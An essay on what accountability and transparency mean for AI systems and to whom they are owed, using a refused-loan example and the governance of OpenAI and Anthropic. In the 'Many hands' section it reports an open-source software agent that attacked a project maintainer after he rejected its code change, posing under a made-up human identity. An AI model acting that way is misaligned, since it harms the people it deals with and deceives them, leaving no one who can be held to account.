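# Transparency and accountability for AI systems: what they mean and to whom they are owed

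## What accountability and transparency mean, and what a definition has to specify

Laws, company policies and research papers commonly require artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the organisations that make or use them, to be transparent and accountable. Roughly speaking, transparency means that information about an AI system or the organisation behind it is available. Accountability means that an organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to somebody who can judge it, and may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable.

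Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, notes that scholars trace much of the modern notion of transparency to the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who called it "publicity". Accountability comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned, and his agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), points out that the relationship has since almost completely reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Both words have also gained enough other meanings that an organisation can promise accountability without making clear what it has promised, or to whom.

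### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because her credit score is too low. The bank bought the score from a firm that produces credit scores with a machine-learning model. In AI policy, the scoring firm is called the developer (or the provider, in EU law), the bank is the deployer, and the woman is an affected person, meaning someone whose interests the system affects, whether or not she uses it.

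Several parties might now want an account. The applicant will ask why the bank refused her, whether the data about her were correct, and whether a person will look at the case again. The bank may ask the scoring firm what data went into the model, how often it is wrong, and whether it works as well on this bank's customers as on the people in the training data. A financial regulator will care more about the pattern than about one refusal, and will ask whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups and whether the bank ever checked. Shareholders will ask whether the score actually predicts default and whether it exposes the bank to lawsuits. A reporter who has heard of a dozen similar cases will ask who knew about them.

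An answer that satisfies one of these parties may be useless to another. A table of error rates by age and ethnic group is very useful to the regulator, but the applicant learns nothing from it about her own file. The parties also differ in what they can do if the answer is bad or never comes. The regulator can fine the bank, the bank can cancel its contract with the scoring firm, and the shareholders can vote out the directors, while the reporter can only publish. What the applicant can do depends on the law where she lives. Her only option may be to try another bank, which may well have bought the same score.

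### Accountability as a relation

Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation, so a superior, a journalist, a court and an audit office can all be forums. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for an observer to check whether a given official or agency was accountable. At the time, commentators were complaining of "accountability deficits" in the European Union while using the word for almost anything good, including openness, fairness, efficiency and responsiveness.

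Giving an account happens in stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, explains and justifies its conduct. The forum then questions the actor, perhaps because the information or the conduct seems inadequate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences may follow. In the loan case, the bank would tell the applicant that her score fell below its threshold and which entries in her record lowered the score. She would dispute an entry or whether it should count, and somebody would decide whether the refusal stands. If the bank sends a form letter and ignores her reply, she has received information but has not held the bank to account.

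Scholars disagree about whether the last stage, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, which would make accountability the same as answerability, the duty to inform and to justify. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though nobody has to be punished, because otherwise an actor could supply information and ignore the forum's judgment. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) obtain redress without the power to impose a penalty, and because forums sometimes reward actors. The forum does not have to bring about the consequences itself: an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. So the reporter may qualify as a forum even though she can only publish, provided the bank feels obliged to answer her.

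The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the scoring firm posts a description of its model on its website, it has been transparent, but it has not answered to anyone. For Bovens, this kind of openness supplies forums with information and is a precondition of accountability. If the bank consults a panel of customers before buying the score, that is participation, which informs a later decision, whereas an account concerns past conduct. If the bank orders the firm to drop a variable from the model, that is control, which is broader than accountability because an order can change someone's conduct without requiring them to justify it.

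O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) argue that Bovens's definition is too narrow, because an actor standing before a forum is only one of the settings in which people hold each other to account. They propose two more, the "agora" and the "bazaar", the latter rooted in ground-level exchange. They have a point about markets, since a scoring firm may fear quietly losing customers more than any hearing. But Bovens's definition lets an observer decide whether a given arrangement counts as accountability, and much of the literature on AI accountability starts from it.

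### Accountability as a virtue, and its neighbours

People who call for companies to be "more accountable" often have no forum in mind. They want the company to behave well by being open, listening and admitting mistakes. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, called this usage accountability as a virtue and distinguished it from accountability as a mechanism, the relation he had defined three years earlier. He found the virtue sense especially common in American debate, and the mechanism sense in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. People disagree about the content of the virtue, which varies with the role, the period and the politics of whoever is judging. It is also easy to invoke. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills before the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, which found that between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability"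 in the title and that most of them hardly used the word again.

An organisation can be accountable in one sense but not the other. A bank may treat applicants with scrupulous fairness although nobody has the power to question it, and it then has the virtue without the mechanism. Another bank may be secretive and grudging, yet answer to a regulator that reads its files and fines it. Assessing the virtue therefore means looking at conduct, as the charity One World Trust did when it scored thirty large organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. Assessing the mechanism means checking whether forums have the independence and the powers to get an answer.

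People often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) distinguish moral responsibility, which can be a matter between a person and her own conscience, from accountability, which requires scrutiny from outside, so that someone accountable only to herself is not accountable. Either can exist without the other. A data scientist at the scoring firm may know that she cut corners and never have to tell anyone, and the head of the bank may have to answer for a refusal he had no part in.

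Philosophers disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes a prominent view on which people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. Writers on computing have tended to tie the two less closely. Helen Nissenbaum held that a person can be accountable for harm caused by a subordinate, a pet or a machine. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further and argued that an AI system can itself be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Their claim looks doubtful on Bovens's definition, because the scoring model has not justified anything to the applicant, even though deleting it might be sensible.

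Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to bear a cost, usually by paying compensation. Giving an account can lead to liability, but liability can also arise without an account. Under strict liability, a court can make a firm pay even if it was not at fault. The applicant might therefore win damages and still not know why the bank refused her.

### Seven features and four goals

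Novelli and colleagues make the fullest attempt to apply this idea of accountability to AI. They define it as answerability and set three conditions. The first is authority recognition, which requires the actor to accept that the forum has standing to ask for answers. Otherwise, reporting is voluntary and the actor can stop. The second is interrogation, which requires the actor to be open to questions from outside. The third is limitation of power, which requires the forum's monitoring to restrain how the actor uses the power others have delegated to it.

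Any particular arrangement then has seven features, each of which corresponds to a question. The first column of cases below uses their own example of a bank loan, and the other two columns apply the same features to the purchased score. Their "agent" is Bovens's "actor".

| Feature | Applicant questions bank | Bank questions scoring firm | Regulator questions bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Granting a loan | A contract to supply scores | Supervision of lending |
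| Range (about what?) | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness | How the firm built and tested the model | The bank's use of the score on all applicants |
| Agent (who?) | The bank | The scoring firm | The bank |
| Forum (to whom?) | The customer | The bank | The regulator |
| Standard (according to what?) | Freedom from discriminatory data | Accuracy promised in the contract | Lending and discrimination law |
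| Process (how?) | A request for an explanation | A test on the bank's own records | An inspection |
| Implications (what follows?) | Possibly a revised decision | Repair, refund or cancellation | Approval, an order or a fine |

The bank appears in the table as both an actor and a forum. A single refusal could set off all three inquiries, but the entries in almost every row differ by forum. Novelli and colleagues give logical priority to the context, arguing that the other features cannot be identified without it. But the refused loan belongs to three contexts, so somebody still has to decide which inquiries the applicant, the bank or the regulator has a right to start.

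They tie accountability to delegation, but delegation alone does not explain why the loan applicant would be owed an account. In their view, a principal hands a task to an agent, and the agent then answers for how it carried the task out. For simplicity they assume that the principal and the forum are the same party, and they say that nothing in their argument depends on this. That works for the bank and the scoring firm, and for the shareholders. But the applicant delegated nothing to anyone. She asked for a loan, and a firm she may never have heard of scored her. Their own example makes the customer the forum, so they evidently think she has a right to an account. If she does, the right must come from somewhere else, perhaps from a legislature that acts on her behalf, or from the fact that the decision affects her.

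They also distinguish four goals that an accountability policy can serve. Compliance binds the actor to ethical, legal or technical standards. Report ensures that the actor records its conduct and can explain it. Oversight involves examining evidence and evaluating conduct, and enforcement attaches consequences to the findings. A lawmaker worried about credit scores could require tests before any bank uses one (compliance), a reason for each refusal (report), inspections (oversight) or compensation (enforcement), and could say that any one of these alone makes the bank accountable.

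Whether that description would be fair depends on the definition of accountability. Novelli and colleagues link compliance to the broad sense of accountability as a virtue, but a bank can meet every technical standard without answering to anyone. At the other extreme, they quote the business ethicist John Kaler, who thinks the power to punish is, if anything, closer to accountability than giving information is. Under Bovens's definition, neither compliance nor punishment is enough on its own, because one party must also give an account to another.

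### Transparency of what, and in which direction

A call for transparency can sound complete without specifying any details. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, warn that the term's shifting uses hinder both design and policy. A definition has to specify, among other things, what should be visible. It could be information about the model, the trained program itself, such as its code, training data and typical errors. The system is larger, and in the loan case includes the bank's threshold and the clerk who may or may not be allowed to overrule it. The organisation is larger still, and information about it includes why the bank bought this score, what it tested and who signed the contract. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, defend a broad concept of this kind against the narrower "algorithmic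 transparency". *Transparency of What?* instead distinguishes an algorithm's goals and uses, its data, the working of the model, and the reasons for a decision. The applicant mostly wants the reasons, which a complete description of the model might not contain in any form she could use.

Transparency also has a direction, and Heald distinguishes four. Transparency is upwards when those higher in a hierarchy can watch those below, as a regulator watches a bank. It is downwards when the governed can watch those who govern them, as citizens might check whether the regulator does its job. Inwards transparency lets outsiders see into an organisation, and outwards transparency lets the organisation see its surroundings. Heald intends these labels to be neutral, and employees may experience what their employer calls transparency as surveillance.

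The scheme is useful because it shows imbalances. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the EU's Digital Services Act and the systems that recommend content on social media. The paper classed the relation between platform and user as horizontal, because the two are formally equal parties to a contract, but found a large imbalance, since platforms observe their users on a massive scale while users see little of how the platforms work. A loan applicant is in much the same position, because the bank can see years of her payments while she sees only a letter. The paper adds that some risks show up only in aggregate, so no single user could detect them however much the platform told her. Discrimination in lending, too, can often be detected only by comparing thousands of refusals.

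Disclosure means releasing information, even if nobody understands it, whereas an explanation has to make sense to a particular audience. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released code showing how its content-moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Heald makes a related distinction between nominal transparency, which satisfies the rules on paper, and effective transparency, which needs an audience able to obtain, understand and use the information. Nominal transparency can keep rising while effective transparency falls, and he calls the gap between them a "transparency illusion". *Transparent to whom?* (2018) goes further, concluding that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

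Transparency does not amount to accountability, even when it comes with a good explanation. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, describe transparency as passive because it lets people see for themselves how a system works, whereas an actor giving an account has to come forward and explain how it works and why. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) find that calls for transparency often assume a link with accountability that is far from simple. They also note that transparency, once a democratic and economic idea, is acquiring technical meanings. For example, an engineer who has made a credit model interpretable and a legislator who wants to know why the bank bought it can both say they are working on transparency.

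### Why the definitions remain unsettled

In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The summary on the Commission's page describes accountability in an almost circular way, calling for mechanisms to ensure "responsibility and accountability", but it adds two more concrete items, auditability and redress. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) puts auditability and risk management under accountability. Its glossary, as Novelli and colleagues quote it, describes accountability as "the idea that one is responsible for their action" and must be able to explain one's aims and reasons. The glossary also allows that the term may express an ethical standard that falls short of legal consequences. An actor could meet this description even if no one ever asked it to explain itself.

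The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, states the duty more firmly. Article 5 makes the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data, responsible for complying with principles such as fairness and data minimisation, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In the loan case, this would apply to the bank. But the clause does not specify to whom the controller must demonstrate compliance, and the applicant may never see a file that satisfies a data protection authority. Novelli and colleagues examined a draft of the AI Act and found that it used the term "accountability" without defining it, and that its duties varied with the level of risk.

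Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier review in which almost half of the papers used the term "accountability" without defining it. They read 67 articles from several disciplines and extracted thirteen dimensions, which they grouped under six themes: trigger, entity, situation, forum, criteria and sanctions. The list is helpful and overlaps heavily with the seven features above, but it gives no basis for choosing a forum. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forum out of its short definition, which treats accountability chiefly as understanding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. The bank could meet this definition by naming its head of credit, even if that person never spoke to the applicant.

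Lechterman surveyed the rival meanings of accountability in AI ethics and concluded that people who disagree about it often talk past each other. Some treat accountability as a master virtue, roughly equivalent to being morally justifiable. Others use the term more narrowly, to mean checking that an algorithm complies with existing law. Some apply it to designers and deployers, others to the machines. His own view is closer to the narrow one. He thinks an account can show whether someone met a standard, but not what the standard should be. A credit-rating algorithm might widen access to loans and reduce defaults, as its designers intended, and still treat certain people unfairly. Whether that counts as a wrong depends on moral questions that reporting can't settle. He grants that demanding an account can still expose egregious conduct and push people to say what the standard ought to be.

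The most useful distinction in Lechterman's survey for deciding to whom accountability is owed comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron's *Accountability* (2014) also separates two conceptions of the term and recommends the narrower. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates power to another and checks how the other uses it. Forensic accountability concerns who caused a wrong and who should answer for it, whether or not the parties had any prior arrangement. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which by one well-known analysis is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders have agent accountability in mind and its critics have forensic accountability in mind, so both sides can be right in their own terms without settling the argument.

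The refused loan can produce the same deadlock. The scoring firm may truthfully say that it has opened its records to the bank, passed the bank's tests and met every term of the contract. The applicant may reply that she is the one the firm scored, and that nobody there will take her call. Better definitions would help them see that they are talking about different relationships, but would not settle which relationship the firm ought to have. To settle that, they would need to agree on who counts as a rightful forum and what gives them that standing. The basis could be having handed over the power, having to live with its effects, being a member of the public, or knowing enough to judge.

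## The view that organisations answer to those who gave them their power

On one view, an organisation owes an account to whoever gave it its power. The scoring firm answers to the bank that hired it, and the bank's directors answer to the shareholders who elected them. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call this the delegation model. They contrast it with its main rival, the participation model, which gives the right to hold the powerful to account to the people their actions affect.

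The two models rest on different ideas of what makes power legitimate. Defenders of delegation think that power becomes authority only when someone confers it for a purpose, so abusing it breaches the trust of whoever conferred it. Defenders of participation think that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, because nobody else knows and cares about their interests as well as they do.

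In a democracy the two models rarely conflict, because voters both choose the government and live under it. They can conflict elsewhere, as they do at the World Bank, which answers to governments far more than to the people its decisions affect. Grant and Keohane observe that senior officials there have to resign if they badly antagonise the United States, and under the delegation model this is how accountability should work.

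Delegation has two versions. In the principal–agent version, the agent should do what the principal wants. In the trustee version, the person in office has discretion and may defy the wishes of those who put her there, as a judge sometimes must, provided she stays within her powers and serves the purpose of the office. The difference matters for AI companies, some of which say they hold their powers for the benefit of humanity.

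### The case for delegation

Someone who hands over a task has usually said what the task is. If the bank's contract with the scoring firm promises a certain error rate, the firm knows the standard in advance, and the bank can test the scores against its own records. The bank can also cancel the contract, so it doesn't need a regulator or newspaper to make the firm respond. By signing, the firm accepted the bank's right to question it.

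The rival model, in which organisations answer to the people they affect, makes it hard to decide who is owed an account. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. When power has been delegated, a share register or a contract settles such disputes quickly. Grant and Keohane add that when people delegate a power instead of exercising it themselves, it is clear whom to blame, and they can judge the result without having taken part in producing it.

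This is a good argument if somebody delegated the power, knows what they asked for, and can take the power back. It isn't obvious that any of these conditions holds for a company that trains the most capable AI models.

### Who delegates to an AI company?

Grant and Keohane themselves warn that multinational firms gained their power either without authorisation or without authorisation from anyone who represents the world's population. Nobody commissioned the leading AI developers to build their systems, but shareholders give them money, customers give them business, and states give them legal status as companies.

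Investors who bought shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got little power over the company, although shareholders seem the obvious people to have delegated power to it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when the company went public in November 2026, it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that US law requires before a public offering, one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a company whose members are the seven co-founders holds that share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular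 AI, 2026) points out that selling more ordinary shares would not dilute this majority.

An unhappy shareholder can therefore sell, but cannot hope to outvote the founders. Grant and Keohane call this pressure market accountability and class it as a form of participation, alongside pressure from consumers. So shareholders, whom the delegation model seems to fit best, have roughly the same power as consumers who can buy elsewhere.

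Some investors have other sources of leverage. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, and Zinner reports that it also bought about $1 billion of the stock. Google bought about $10 billion, and Anthropic could still request another $10 billion from it, subject to conditions. A funder that attaches conditions to future money can ask questions that an ordinary shareholder cannot. A supplier, however, may be more concerned with whether Anthropic can pay it than with safety.

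Customers also delegate power to developers, and large customers can bargain. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had approximately 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. Firms that sell to businesses also tend to score higher on transparency than those that sell to consumers, which fits the idea that a customer with a contract gets answers. But a developer may refuse to act as the agent of even a very large customer. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d’Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over which of them should set the terms for using Claude, including safeguards against mass surveillance. The contract at risk was worth $200 million, little more than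 one per cent of the $17 billion in revenue that Rijo reports for the third quarter alone, so the threat to cancel it was a weak sanction.

That leaves voters, acting through the state. States allow companies to exist, and legislatures can impose duties on them. But it is a stretch to say that voters delegated the building of AI models to anybody. The state has a stronger claim where a charity is involved, because public officials supervise charities. That supervision gave the state a direct role in the control of OpenAI.

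### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

In October 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds.

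Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders normally choose the other three through their special share.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors? | The foundation, for every seat | The trust for four seats, normally the founders for three |
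| What does the controlling body own? | 26% of the company | One special share with no economic rights |
| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive decides, but the foundation's safety committee can halt it | Management, under the board's oversight; the trust does not run the company |
| How does the controlling body learn what is going on? | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board | Through the directors it elects, and advance notice of certain board actions |
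| Who stands over the controlling body? | State attorneys general | Founders and employees acting together |

On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It also comes closer to being a genuine delegator, since the non-profit existed before the commercial company and set it up. Anthropic, by contrast, existed before its trust and created it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter after a funding round to create the trust's special shares. An actor that designs its own forum may do so in good faith, but it also chooses how strong the forum is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

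The power to halt a release also differs in kind from the power to dismiss directors. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always comes after an act, from checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring someone else's consent. For example, a president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. OpenAI's safety committee holds something like a veto, whereas the main power of Anthropic's trust is to replace directors whose conduct it dislikes. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he could not recall any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

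Neither body can judge actions it does not know about. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's original terms entitle it to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the business. OpenAI's foundation has easier access to information because so many of its directors also sit on the company's board, but this overlap makes it less independent. OpenAI has taken some steps to counter this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

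Outsiders know even less. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops noted that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public, that the trust had no duty to file anything publicly, and that trustees elect their own successors. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". This is a fair point and a familiar difficulty with the trustee version of delegation, because giving an overseer more discretion leaves fewer standards to check her conduct against.

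OpenAI's 2018 charter said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and Anthropic's stated purpose is also to benefit humanity in the long term, by developing advanced AI responsibly. But humanity as a whole cannot appoint anyone or request records of meetings. The foundation and the trust act on its behalf, so they are trustees for people who never chose them or delegated power to them. This might still be better than having no one in the role.

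In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to withdraw the mandate of its chief executive, Sam Altman, by dismissing him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety. This is a single case under an older structure, but it suggests that a legal right to dismiss someone is of little use if the company cannot function without that person.

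### What investors learn

Unlike humanity as a whole, investors in a listed company have a legal claim to some information. In US securities law, that claim depends on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended the test to decisions to buy and sell shares. It also held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, so an unlikely event can be material if it would transform the business.

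A company must disclose a material fact only when a specific rule requires it or when silence would make its other statements misleading. Registration statements carry particular risk because the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over material errors and omissions in them without proving that the company meant to deceive.

The test has to deal with uncertain but potentially enormous developments, such as AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that Anthropic (2023) describes as voluntary, includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic filed its first registration statement on 26 October 2026. Rijo found that an amendment of 2 November added a warning to the risk factors that the company "may imminently meet" the definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports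 that in a second amendment, eight days later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before that filing, the company published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner rightly says that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the safety report would have missed the news about the research, which was more important.

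This is a success for disclosure to investors. They promptly received a specific and rather uncomfortable statement in a public document that exposes the company to lawsuits. But they had no vote that could slow the research. Many would also have seen faster research as a reason to buy, whereas the threshold is in a safety policy because faster research may be dangerous. Mowshowitz complains that the original filing mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down the danger to make the company sound normal. Nobody had checked the contents on the investors' behalf, and the cover of the Anthropic filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

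### People outside the chain

The loan applicant delegated nothing to anyone, so she appears in none of these arrangements. If only those who delegate power can demand an account of its use, she cannot demand one from the scoring firm, however badly it treats her. Grant and Keohane make the general point that people who think only of delegation will overlook firms' lack of accountability, because firms' power never depended on delegation.

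A defender of delegation can reply that the applicant has her own chain of delegation, because she votes for a legislature that creates a regulator, and the regulator questions the bank. This may be enough for many domestic harms, but it works only where the law applies. Someone in another country who loses out because of an American developer's model has no vote in the United States, and her own government may have little power over the developer. Grant and Keohane warn that making governments more accountable to their own citizens can even work against people beyond their borders.

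Another reply is to widen the company's own duties. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware's corporation statute, however, directors owe those people no duty on account of their interests, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors must therefore consider the applicant's interests, but she cannot sue them for failing to do so.

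Outsiders with no formal standing can still damage a company's reputation. In the late 1990s, activists attacked the sportswear maker Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories, although it had not necessarily broken any law. But Grant and Keohane judge that such pressure constrains brand-name firms in consumer markets more than anonymous ones. It would probably do less to constrain the firm that scored the loan applicant, which is largely unknown to the public.

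### Many hands

Delegation can also fail the people inside the chain. Suppose a data broker sold the scoring firm a record with an old error, and the firm's model gave that entry great weight. Suppose also that the bank set its threshold without testing it on applicants like this one, and a software agent sent the refusal before any clerk saw it. Each company may have met every term of its contract. If the bank asks whether the model performed as promised, the scoring firm may truthfully say yes. The wrong resulted from how these steps combined, which no contract covered.

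This is the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 among four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and A. Feder Cooper and colleagues revisited her list for machine learning in 2022. The other three barriers are treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and claiming the benefits of ownership while disclaiming liability. In *No One to Blame* (2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues object that researchers have mostly studied the four barriers separately, although they can make each other worse. The barriers would do so in the loan case, because the more companies are involved, the easier it is for each to blame the software.

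Systems built on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, add further difficulties. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, distinguish the providers who train the model, the integrators who build an application on it, the deployers who put the application to use and the overseers. Providers change the model after release, and deployers change the instructions and documents it works from, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A bank that delegated a task to last month's version may not know what it is relying on now.

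The usual remedy is to give each party duties that match what it controls. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that organisations at every layer of the supply chain answer for their own contribution and pass assurance to the next layer through documentation, certification and contracts. The EU's AI Act already obliges some developers to inform deployers. Buyers can write such requirements into their purchasing terms without waiting for a law, and independent auditors can test claims at each stage.

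Chaturvedi and colleagues show what this might involve in practice. Some applications compare a model's answer with a set of trusted documents and flag it if the documents support too little of it. If the documents support three of an answer's four claims, the score is 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 would send that answer to a human reviewer, while a threshold of 0.7 would let it through without review. This seemingly technical choice determines which errors reach people, so Chaturvedi and colleagues assign it to the layer that holds the application's logic and require a written justification. After an error, a forum would know which decision to ask about and could question the recorded reasons for it.

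They reviewed 122 studies and found that most of the mechanisms in the literature are supported by argument rather than measurement, and that authors often call for human oversight without saying which human reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. This omission matters because an overseer can be blamed for failures she has little power to prevent. Percy and d’Avila Garcez give the example of a therapist who watches over several chatbots and takes over when one produces an alarming message. Assigning duties by control is supposed to rule out such arrangements, but a company with more bargaining power can still write them into the contract.

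The layered approach works best for errors that belong to one layer. The developer answers for a false statement in the documentation, and the bank answers for a badly chosen threshold. The approach works less well when every part is acceptable but the combination causes harm. The deployer is then the natural candidate to answer for the whole, because it chose to combine the parts and can refuse to use them. Yet Percy and d’Avila Garcez also say that developers only weakly understand the new capabilities and limitations of the models they release. This makes it hard for a bank to obtain assurances about those models by contract.

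Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, which they call "constitutive" unaccountability. On their view, being accountable is an institutional status, like being a company director, and some arrangements contain nobody who could hold it. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can produce this result. They found 17 of these in OpenClaw, an open-source software agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after he rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and the person running it could not be identified, so the software was the only visible actor. A program cannot meaningfully justify itself to a forum, and it has nothing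 that a penalty could take away.

The count of 17 deserves little weight, since it comes from the researchers' reading of three public sources about a case they chose because it looked revealing. The incident itself is harder to dismiss, because questioning along the chain of delegation could not have helped the maintainer without a person at the other end. But Nguyen and colleagues accept that this is true only while the set-up stays as it is. A rule that every such agent must carry the name of the person or company running it would give the maintainer someone to question. The rule would be hard to enforce, since anyone can download the code and run it under a false name.

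## The view that organisations answer to the people their systems affect

On this view, the scoring firm has power over an important part of the loan applicant's life, so it owes her a justification for how it uses that power, whether or not she ever agreed to it. Under the delegation model, she has no claim on the firm. Political theorists call the underlying idea the all-affected principle. They mostly use it to argue about who should have a say before a decision, but it can also apply to who may demand an account afterwards.

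### Why being affected might be enough

Consent normally reduces what an organisation owes people. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's prices can eat elsewhere, so the owner doesn't owe her an explanation. The loan applicant can't walk away so easily, because the next bank may have bought the same score, and without credit she may be unable to buy a car or a home. If the firm scores people on grounds they can neither find out nor dispute, she is at its mercy even when her score is correct. On this argument, her claim is stronger because she never agreed to the arrangement.

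Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, wants all AI to be accountable to the people it affects, and compares them with the English barons of 1215. The barons had no reliable way to question or restrain the king, so Magna Carta set up a forum of 25 of them. Any four could bring a grievance to the king and claim immediate redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force. Kun thinks people who face a powerful and inscrutable AI system need similar protection. He includes sanctions because understanding a system does not by itself correct the imbalance of power. He dismisses the idea that unhappy customers can simply stop buying, which he likens to a king inviting the barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much.

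The comparison is vivid, but Kun gives little argument for his claim that being affected creates the right. He also writes mostly about users, and the applicant has never used the scoring model. The barons are not much like her either. They were among the king's most powerful subjects, and they got their forum because they had soldiers. The king's decisions also affected peasants, but none of the 25 were peasants.

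Vredenburgh adds to this argument in *The Right to Explanation*, where she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify the limit, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest under threat, that the alternatives would protect that interest less well, and that the burden is tolerable. The interest is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent themselves to those who make decisions about them. It includes having some input into the rules, planning how to satisfy them, and getting mistakes corrected.

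People can do little of this if they don't know the rules. In Washington, D.C., the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals. A teacher who doesn't know what such a model rewards cannot plan to do better or tell whether it has made a mistake about her. Vredenburgh adds that planning depends on being able to correct mistakes, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something that an error could take away.

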